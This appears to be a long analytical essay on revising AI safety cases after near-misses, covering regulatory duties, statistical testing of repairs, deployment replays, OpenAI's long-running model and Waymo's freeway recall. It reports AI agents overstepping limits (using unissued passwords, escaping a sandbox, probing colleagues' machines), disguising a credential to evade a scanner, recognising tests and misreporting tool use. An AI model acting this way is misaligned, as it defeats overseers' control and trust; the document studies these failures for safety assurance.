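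Companies must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has "materially undermined" the justification. The code's examples of such grounds include "serious incidents and/or near misses involving the model or a similar model". A near-miss at one company can therefore oblige another to review its own report. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, the company must take measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, adding safeguards and reassessing the risk.

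The deadlines for updates are looser than those for reporting incidents. A company has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish an update, and then five business days to give it to the EU's AI Office. The company can delay by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. If the company is changing the model deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing the change. Each update includes a log of what changed and why, which would help a later reviewer look for thresholds that changed after an event.

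OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets this duty, but its wording is narrower than the code's in ways that matter for near-misses. It gives "a serious incident" as an example of a reason to update and does not mention near-misses. The code also requires a new report on a company's most capable models every six months, unless a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) are unchanged. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update, and its exception mentions only capabilities. The office agent's 12 attempts revealed a tendency, while its capabilities had not changed. OpenAI's list of examples is not complete, and the code's own wording still applies to the company, but employees are more likely to follow OpenAI's shorter document.

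Other companies have made looser commitments. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for reviewing a safety case after deployment as well as before. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. A regular schedule helps against slow drift, but if a near-miss happens the week after a report, months could pass before the next one covers it. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reviews complaints that earlier company policies had no clear mechanism for regular updates. He proposes using policies and safety cases to correct each other, so that a weak safety case leads to stronger safeguards and, if necessary, a change in the policy.

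Developers can fulfill these duties only if they know how to revise a safety case. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues described the methods for frontier AI as early-stage, and nobody had yet researched when and how to update a safety case. The proposals made since then have hardly been applied to deployed frontier models. Most safety cases for frontier AI also begin at release, as Feakins and colleagues complained, and this limits the available repairs. If an agent uses passwords it wasn't given because its training rewarded finishing tasks by any means, the best repair may be to change the training, but a safety case that begins at release contains no claim about training to revise.

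The company using the office agent has no such duty. Its supplier may have to update a report because of the twelfth attempt, but only if the company tells the supplier about it.

### The cost of frequent updates and the risk of automatic approval

Frequent revision is laborious because each change needs people who understand the argument. Kelly and McDermid found that tracing the effects of a change by hand was impractical for all but trivial examples. While the EU's code was still a draft, industry critics objected that its six-month updates would divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents. Denney and colleagues also describe an older view that an argument should rarely change after approval, because needing to change it shows that it was invalid to begin with.

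That view is too strict for AI agents, whose models and tools change every few months, but its warning is sensible. If the argument changes every week, nobody can say what the original approval was for. The company can avoid this by updating the measurements daily but revising the argument only when an indicator crosses its threshold or an event contradicts a claim.

The threshold determines how often somebody has to revise the numbers. Under the simple updating rule, they would have to do so whenever an agent exceeded five attempts, which an agent exactly at its limit would do in 38% of 25-day periods. With the threshold of ten, they would have to do so in about 3% of periods, but a year has between 14 and 15 periods, so the company still has a better than one in three chance of at least one false alarm a year. Herd and Heinemann suggest reacting only when a drop in confidence lasts for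 a set time. This would reduce false alarms from noisy measurements, but it would be a mistake for an event like the twelfth attempt, which may not recur until it does harm.

Automation makes a safety case easier to update, but letting it also decide whether to approve a change can be risky. In Denney and Pai's runway example, the first relaxation of the safeguard raised the risk by 49%, yet the official risk category stayed at "Low". Software that approved any change within the same category would have approved that one. It could also have approved several more small increases that stayed within the category.

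*ACCESS* (2024), a method for building safety cases around engineering models, uses software to check continuously whether the case is still valid. It does not let that software control the system, so that a faulty check can't cause an accident. This rule seems too broad for AI agents, since pausing an office agent by mistake does little harm and waiting for a person to step in may allow a great deal of it.

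A better rule for the office agent would let software pause the agent, narrow its permissions or mark a claim as unsupported without human approval. Restoring a permission, raising a threshold or marking a claim as supported again would require approval from a named person who has read the evidence and was not responsible for the repair. The company should also count how often that person refuses. If they refuse none of the requests made in a year, approval has probably become automatic.

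## Testing the fix

The company has deleted the working passwords that the agent could read, retrained the monitor and rewritten the agent's instructions. Its tests now have to show that neither the original failure nor related ones occur, and that the repairs have made nothing else worse. Repeating the twelfth task is the easiest test and probably the least informative, because the people who made the repairs had that task in mind.

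### Replaying the event and varying it

In a replay, the company restores the saved files, tools and permissions from the day of the event and gives the agent the same task again, as OpenAI did with failures of a long-running model. The company should replay the event with the unrepaired agent first. If that agent tries the password in one replay out of 20, the repaired agent needs 59 clean replays before the company can be 95% confident that its rate is lower, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the unrepaired agent never repeats the attempt, the replay is missing something that mattered on the day, and clean runs by the repaired agent are very weak evidence that the fix works.

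One repair can also hide whether another works. With the passwords gone, the agent can't try one, so a replay would pass even if the new instructions and the retrained monitor were useless. The company should put a password for a dummy account back into the document and test each repair with the others switched off. It can test the monitor without the agent by running the monitor on the recorded login.

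The next step is to change the details one at a time, such as using an access key instead of a password, a chat message instead of a document, or a supplier's account instead of an employee's. This helps to show where a repair stops working. But related failures may look different from the original. In 2025, researchers found that AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in fictional tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of misbehaviour by frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A retest that looked only for blackmail would have missed all four. For the office agent, the other 11 attempts are the obvious place to look for failures related to the twelfth.

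To check that nothing else got worse, the company should rerun the 300 staged attempts that the old monitor stopped. This would expose a serious decline but could miss a small one. If retraining had raised the monitor's miss rate on those attempts from 0.1% to 0.5%, it would still have a 22% chance of stopping all 300.

The company also has to count how often the new monitor blocks legitimate work, since a monitor that blocked everything would pass every test for misses. It can run both monitors over the logs of the 50,000 live tasks and have people review only the cases where the monitors disagree. If the new monitor wrongly blocked one task in 200, staff would have to clear ten false alarms a day, and they might well start dismissing real alarms too.

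### Keeping some tests from the repair team

A repair team that can see the test cases will tailor the repair to those cases, often unintentionally. Somebody else should therefore write a second set and withhold it until the repairs are finished. It is better to withhold whole types of case, such as everything involving access keys, than to split one set at random. If ten cases are rewordings of one scenario and the team sees five of them, the other five test little more than whether the repair survives rewording.

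Withheld cases also become a less reliable test each time the team reuses them. Suppose the withheld set has 40 staged attempts and the monitor must stop all of them to pass. A monitor that misses 8% of attempts has only a 3.6% chance of passing. If the team submits ten equally bad versions that fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. The people holding the cases should record every submission and write new cases after a failure. The team will need some information about which cases failed to make a better repair, but the holders should reveal as little as possible, because any case they reveal becomes part of the visible set.

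### Why training on the failure can mislead

The best evidence on this problem in AI comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in the fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

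Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Training it on new examples, in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values while declining, reduced the rate to about 3%. Using roughly three times as much of this second kind of text reduced it to about 1%.

Training on near-copies of the test nearly eliminated misbehaviour on it, but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The model can learn to recognise a certain kind of scene and behave well in it, while behaving much as before elsewhere.

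A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, so the AI itself was never tempted. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, and skipping that step raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%.

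The same gap appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on near-copies, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in other ways. The experiments are also limited, since they mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models, the audits cover a finite list of failures, and the researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

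Training directly on a failure is still reasonable when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of one specific way around a model's safeguards. The monitor's failure to recognise a borrowed password may be this narrow, though the company would need to test it on the withheld access-key cases to find out. The agent's habit of stepping outside its tasks is broader. If the new instructions forbid the 12 things it did, and it then repeats those 12 tasks without doing them, this shows that it follows the list but is little evidence that it won't overstep in other ways. In either case, once the team has trained on a test, the company needs a different test to measure the result.

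### How many tests the repair needs

To meet claim 2, the company has to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts. At 95% confidence, this takes 299 staged attempts without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the company allows one miss, the test takes 473 attempts.

A good monitor is more likely to pass the longer test. One that misses only 0.1% of attempts has a 74% chance of catching all 299, but a 92% chance of missing no more than one of 473. The company has to choose between the tests in advance, because if it plans 299 attempts and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a miss, a monitor exactly at the 1% limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

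But 1% is no longer good enough. The live record puts the upper bound on the attempt rate at 3.9 in 10,000 tasks, or about 285 attempts a year. If that rate stays the same and one missed attempt in ten does serious harm, the monitor can miss at most

0.1 / (285 × 1/10) = 0.35%

of attempts. Showing this takes about 850 staged attempts without a miss. The company could relax the requirement if it first showed that the new instructions had brought the attempt rate back below 1 in 10,000, but that needs far more tests of its own.

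| What the company wants to show, at 95% confidence | With no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses under 1% of attempts | 299 attempts | 473 attempts |
| The monitor misses under 0.35% of attempts | about 850 attempts | about 1,350 attempts |
| The agent makes an attempt in under 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks | 47,400 tasks |
| The agent causes under 0.1 serious harms a year | 30 years | 47 years |

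Here too, rewordings of the same scenario provide less evidence than independent attempts. If the 850 attempts came from 85 scenarios in ten wordings each, again with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 155 independent attempts. The bound would then be 1.9%, which exceeds even the old limit.

The company can't just put the agent back to work and wait, because the thirty years in the last row of the table is longer than any version of the agent will exist. The count also applies only if the system stays the same.

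Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed how general this limit is. Suppose somebody knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a month without failing has only an even chance of getting through another month. For a 90% chance of a harm-free year, which is roughly what the office agent's limit implies, the company would first need nine harm-free years. Aircraft makers must show fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For even odds of a billion hours without such a failure, on the record alone, they would first have to observe a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

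Someone who starts with strong reasons to trust a system needs less testing. But if the test is a thousand times shorter than the period it is meant to cover, nearly all the final confidence comes from those initial reasons. Better statistics can't make up for the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable, for example by adding simple, separate safeguards. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which nobody could assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

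The office agent's safety case avoids the long wait by estimating serious harms from more frequent events, but this works only if the agent and the monitor fail independently. The staged attempts should therefore focus on the kinds of work where the agent misbehaves most.

### When the repaired system fails its test

If the retrained monitor misses a staged attempt, the engineers find the reason, repair the monitor again and ask for another test. The natural rule is to treat the repaired version as a new system and repeat the whole test. This seems strict because the attempts the monitor stopped before the miss no longer count.

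Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that repeating the same test after a fix can be too lenient. In their example, the operator of a nuclear reactor wanted 99% confidence that its emergency shutdown software failed less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If engineers restart this test after every failure, even a bad system will eventually pass by luck. An early failure is also evidence about the quality of the whole system, including the parts nobody has repaired.

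Their first rule therefore counts all the tests and all the failures together. With one failure, the total rises to 6,635 demands, and with two it rises to 8,402. The length of the retest depends on when the failure happened:

| Demand on which the system failed | Further clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 |

Under this rule, the retest after a late failure is shorter than the original test. Littlewood and Wright thought a failed test should always count against the system, so they preferred a second rule. It requires a high enough chance that the system will get through a stated number of future demands without failing, rather than a limit on the failure rate. If the original test under the second rule also requires 4,602 demands without a failure, a failure on the last one means a retest of at least 4,627.

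The company could require a 95% chance that the monitor stops the next 15 attempts, about a month's worth at the live rate. If the company starts with no opinion about the miss rate, it needs 284 staged attempts without a miss. One miss raises the total to 577, so if the monitor misses the 284th attempt, the repaired version has to stop the next 293. The rule gives no credit for the fix because nobody knows how much of the total risk came from that fault, though a manager may find this unfair when the engineers have just fixed it.

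Neither rule accounts for a repair that makes the system worse. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this problem but leave it unsolved, because a bad repair could do almost unlimited damage to reliability. Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that running the software for a long time without seeing a new fault seems to be the only way to become confident that a repair introduced none.

Repeated repairs also bring less and less improvement, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also report that in some large systems, a repair eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. If the monitor needs a fifth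 or sixth repair, the company should consider replacing it or giving the agent less access.

### How much of the old record still counts

The old monitor faced 312 attempts and missed one, and the company would like that record to count as evidence for the retrained monitor. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics and software, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think this is too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system, but admit that it is hard to say how much the old evidence should count.

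*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to assess the new system. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system is 11%, about a hundred times the 1-in-1,000 limit. Most of this comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse. The assessor hasn't said how much worse, so the worst case is that it fails every time.

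A few tests are enough to dismiss that extreme possibility. After ten clean tests, the worst-case figure is about 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%. Further tests hardly improve the figure, because the assessor never claimed that either system was better than 0.1%.

Suppose the office agent's company has retrained monitors 20 times before. Sixteen of those repairs fixed the fault, two made no difference and two made the monitor worse. Salako and colleagues recommend basing confidence in a repair on this kind of record, which here suggests 90% confidence that the retrained monitor is no worse than the old one. The pooled record gives 95% confidence that the old monitor misses no more than 1.5% of attempts. Under the same method, the worst-case expected miss rate is about 16% before testing and 1.6% after 40 clean staged attempts. That rate can never fall below 1.5%, however many attempts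 the monitor stops. The old record can therefore quickly rule out a disastrous repair, but it can't show that the new monitor meets a limit of 0.35%, or even 1%. The company needs the new tests, or a stronger belief that it can defend, to show that.

Littlewood and colleagues proved that a company can be too optimistic if it uses its beliefs about the old monitor as its starting beliefs about the new one, even if the new one is certainly better. Suppose the repair has turned every possible terrible monitor into a mediocre one. The new monitor is then better in every case, but clean tests are less informative, because testing takes longer to expose a mediocre monitor than a terrible one.

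A very long clean record for the old version can make the new one harder to approve. Salako and colleagues found that, once the record is long enough, the worst case is that the old version was nearly perfect and its replacement is not. The company's record of 312 attempts is far shorter than that.

### Updating on 40 clean attempts

Sixteen of the company's 20 earlier repairs fixed the fault, so its starting estimate that this repair worked is 80%. Suppose the retrained monitor misses 1% of attempts if the repair worked and 8% if it failed, the same share of live attempts that the old monitor missed. The retrained monitor then stops 40 staged attempts in a row.

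- If the repair worked, the chance of this is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%.
- If it failed, the chance is 0.92⁴⁰, or 3.6%.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the repair failed is now

(0.20 × 0.036) / (0.20 × 0.036 + 0.80 × 0.67) = 0.013

or about 1%. If the monitor had missed one of the 40, the probability would have been about 10%.

Forty attempts are enough here only because the calculation allows just two possibilities, and they are far apart. By themselves, 40 clean attempts show only that the miss rate is probably below about 7%. A half-successful repair that left the monitor missing 3% of attempts would have a 30% chance of passing. The update is useful for deciding whether to run the much longer test, but it can't replace that test.

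The calculation also assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they don't, and that in that case a monitor whose repair failed would do as well on the tests as one whose repair worked. The probability of a failed repair after 40 clean attempts then rises from about 1% to about 8%. Running thousands more of the same attempts would never bring it below 7%, so the company has to make the tests more realistic to lower it further.

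### When the model can tell that it is a test

A clean result after a repair could also mean only that the agent recognised the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had the company's GPT-5.2 model read records of its own behaviour and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of records from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of records from real use. Tests were often recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file with a typical name.

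Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests designed to tempt models into scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned 27% of the time that it might be in such a test, compared with 0.02% in real use. The researchers found no such remarks in ordinary coding and mathematics tests. They also found that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in behavioural tests than in replayed conversations. The problem therefore seems worst in the kind of test the office agent's company needs, where a tempting password is in plain view.

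### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's answer to this problem is a method called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take real conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details and delete the old model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply, and other models check it for misbehaviour. Because the conversation up to that point is real, the new model sees few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, almost the same share as for real use.

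The method also produces a forecast that the developer can check after release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had changed the method after the model was released.

Across the releases, they compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). The difficult prompts did little better than chance, which is a poor result for a test of whether a repair has worked.

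The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. Most fell within a factor of two to five of the true rate. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model, mainly because many rates did stay about the same. But they were closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially.

The worst error was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35, about 21 times as high. An operator who used that forecast to confirm a repair would have been badly misled. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, and much less to changes in what users asked. They found this by replaying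 conversations with the same model that had originally answered them, so any difference in the results had to come from the replay itself.

The office agent's company can use the same check. It has records of 50,000 live tasks, in which the old agent made 12 attempts. It should first replay those tasks with the old agent and instructions. If the old agent again makes around 12 attempts, the replay is probably realistic enough to use. If it makes only two or three, the replay is missing something. Once the replay is realistic enough, the company can repeat it with the new instructions. One attempt in 50,000 tasks would give a 95% upper bound of 0.95 in 10,000, just inside the limit in claim 1. But the people who rewrote the instructions have studied the 12 original attempts, so a clean result on the tasks where those attempts occurred deserves little weight.

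An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its tasks depend on files, accounts and other systems that have since changed. Connecting an untested agent to the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one 12% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The office agent's company would need similar copies of its documents and accounts, with dummy passwords.

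Replays also tend to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The automatic checkers can also miss misbehaviour, especially deception that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. And old conversations reflect what people asked of the old system. The company's 50,000 tasks come from only 25 days, so they may not include year-end accounts or staff departures, which the company would have to stage separately.

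## Deciding whether to redeploy

Suppose the retrained monitor stopped all 850 representative staged attempts, and the office agent made one attempt when the company replayed 50,000 old tasks with the new instructions. The 95% upper bounds are 0.35% for the monitor's miss rate and 0.95 in 10,000 for the attempt rate, which together give about 0.024 serious harms a year, a quarter of the limit. Managers want the agent back the next morning. These results are a good reason to bring it back, but a restart depends on more than tests, and the agent could return at anywhere from 100 to 2,000 tasks a day.

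### Conditions for a restart

The "recover" stage of the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has a single practice, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks, and recommend independent outside auditors. Most of this concerns barriers and people, while the conditions for the safety argument come from assurance practice.

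| Condition | Comes from | Where the office agent stands |
|---|---|---|
| The company understands the cause, or has limited what it could do | Both | It has found the passwords, but knows less about why the agent oversteps |
| It has repaired or dropped every contradicted claim | Assurance practice | Claims 1 and 2 have new evidence, and the experts must reassess claim 3 |
| Tests show that the repair works | Both | 850 staged attempts and 50,000 replayed tasks |
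| Somebody has recorded and accepted the remaining doubts | Assurance practice | To do |
| Monitoring would catch a recurrence | Both | Partly, since the monitor could miss the same thing again |
| Somebody able to refuse has reviewed the case | Both | To do |

An operator could follow the guidance and build a stronger barrier but leave a false claim in its safety case, or correct every claim on paper without checking the barrier. After a serious near-miss, it makes sense to require all six conditions. If a credited safeguard stopped the event as predicted, a short review is probably enough.

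Monitoring may be the hardest condition to meet. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost that, because there is too much data for people to read. The office agent's company could have someone read 50 finished tasks a day, but at full volume a random sample of that size would have only a 2.5% chance of including any particular missed attempt.

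Each recorded doubt should name the person who accepted it and give a date or amount of use after which the acceptance lapses. For example, the company could accept, for the agent's first 17,000 live tasks, the doubt that staged attempts may be easier to catch than real ones. Without a limit, a temporary acceptance can become permanent, as happened with NASA's repeated waivers for the O-rings.

### Restarting without knowing the cause

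Investigators sometimes can't find the cause. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston, and nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its battery overheated. The FAA grounded the aircraft. Boeing never established what started the faults inside the battery cells. It made several changes to reduce the chance of a fault, and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft. The FAA approved the new design in April 2013. In January 2014 a battery cell failed in a 787 on the ground in Tokyo, and the box contained the damage.

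The steel box worked regardless of what caused the fault. If the office agent's engineers couldn't explain why the monitor let the login through, the company could look for a similar barrier. For instance, the login system could reject any password or key that the company had not issued to the agent. The company would have to check that this barrier covers every system the agent can reach and doesn't depend on the monitor. Running fewer tasks is a weaker safeguard against an unknown cause, because each task remains as dangerous as before.

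A barrier is less reassuring when it contains a system that looks for ways around it than when it contains something passive, such as a battery. If the company can neither explain the failure nor contain it, it should keep the agent off.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI faced this decision in 2026 with a model it was using only internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the general-purpose model, which was designed to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited use under monitoring, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

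When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way past, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records built on it.

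In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's safeguards had mostly judged one action at a time. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to something nobody would have approved. The company paused access and made four changes:

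- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed "a small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, on 20 July, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

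### How strong OpenAI's evidence was

OpenAI found a plausible cause for some of the failures. Its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and training improved their recall. Forgetting could explain why the model published results it was supposed to keep on Slack. It doesn't explain the disguised credential, since the model knew about the block and wrote that it was getting around the restriction.

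The replay is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI chose situations it had already studied, and acknowledges in a footnote that the model would not necessarily misbehave the same way again, partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test the safeguards. OpenAI also published no counts, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in the miss rate. With a 90% catch rate, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 39% for 10 cases and 16% for 100.

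OpenAI gives three examples of the failures it judged low-severity. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its approval checks turned off, which the task didn't require. In another, it explored other machines assigned to its user and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In the third, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out.

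The grade seems fair for the coding agent and perhaps for the shutdown command, if the machine held only the model's own work. The attempt to enter colleagues' machines is more worrying. It resembles the office agent's twelfth attempt, and its severity depends on what blocked it and what the model could have done inside. OpenAI's account doesn't cover either point. An outside reviewer would probably have asked about both, but might still have agreed with the grade.

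When the new monitor pauses a session, the user examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished. OpenAI has since been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often. This is reasonable, but each adjustment needs a test because it could make the monitor miss more real problems.

OpenAI's report of no serious circumvention since the restart is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. OpenAI published its account one day after an alert exposed the Hugging Face breach. The breach happened during cybersecurity tests, so it does not directly contradict what OpenAI reported about this model, but it shows that the company could miss serious misbehaviour in its own systems that summer.

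The combined evidence is enough to defend limited access under close monitoring, which is all that OpenAI restored. It would have been far too little for a public release.

### The case for learning from limited deployment

OpenAI draws the broader conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. In its view, a developer should therefore start with a small, monitored deployment, pause when something goes wrong, turn the failures into new tests, and only then expand access. OpenAI reports that when it improved the model's results on tests built from real failures, the model also behaved more safely in real use.

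This is persuasive as far as it goes. The office agent's tendency to overstep, for example, came to light only in live use.

The argument has two limits. First, some failures can't be undone, even in a small deployment. OpenAI could close the model's public submission, but the other contestants had already read it. This did little harm because the secret was a faster way to train a small model. Second, OpenAI expects missed failures to have greater consequences as models take on longer and more complex tasks. A small deployment is a much riskier way to learn about a model that could do serious damage in a single session.

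The argument that limited use would be informative also supports almost any restart, because a developer could make it after every failure and usually be right. It is a reason to redeploy gradually, but the developer still needs separate evidence that the system is ready for even limited use.

### Waymo's return to freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates in 15 US cities and metropolitan areas. It began offering public freeway rides in late 2025, at first to selected riders in the Bay Area, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. The main record of what went wrong is Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the agency published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) covers the events of November.

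| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo paused freeway rides and later recalled the software |
| 25 June to late July | | Waymo resumed freeway driving, then public rides |
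| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame | |
| 6 November | A car in San Francisco tried to get past patrol cars that were holding back traffic | |
| 11 November | | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide |

None of the construction-zone events caused a collision or an injury, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering closures where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

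In May, Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". This was the right condition, but the filing doesn't show whether Waymo met it. Waymo describes the defect as the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Those are different faults and need different repairs. Waymo also left the form's cause field blank, both in July and in the version it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, before it had reported a remedy.

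Waymo's new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures in advance, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Slowing down is a good safeguard because it reduces the harm when the software recognises a construction zone late, but it still works only if the software detects that the car might be in one.

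The same dependence may have mattered on 6 November. The software had also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The patrol cars were holding traffic back so that workers could remove debris from a crash. If the software did not detect a possible construction zone there, the improvement would not have applied. Waymo has not confirmed this, but a test with varied details could reveal this kind of gap.

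Waymo brought public freeway rides back gradually, starting in Phoenix, where riders could ask for access (Alvarez, *Waymo is bringing freeway routes back, starting with Phoenix*, 2026). But according to Gizmodo, the company told reporters that it was resuming freeway driving throughout its service area, "including areas with construction". The gradual return limited the number of riders, but the danger came from closures. A more cautious return would have kept the cars off any freeway with a known closure at first, then sent them past closures with safety drivers on board. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect evidence of how the cars handle closures while public freeway rides are paused.

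### Whether a good average answers a specific failure

According to Potter, Waymo calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

This record supports a claim that the cars are safer than human drivers overall, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they recognise a closed freeway lane. The construction-zone events caused no crashes, so they do not appear in a crash count. Freeway rides had also been open to the public for only a small part of the period.

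A 'good' average can include a bad result in a small part of the driving. Suppose freeways made up 2% of the miles, and human drivers crashed equally often per mile on freeways and other roads. If Waymo's cars crashed twice as often as human drivers on freeways and 86% less often elsewhere, their overall crash rate would still be 82% lower. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's freeway record may be excellent, but we can't tell from the overall figure.

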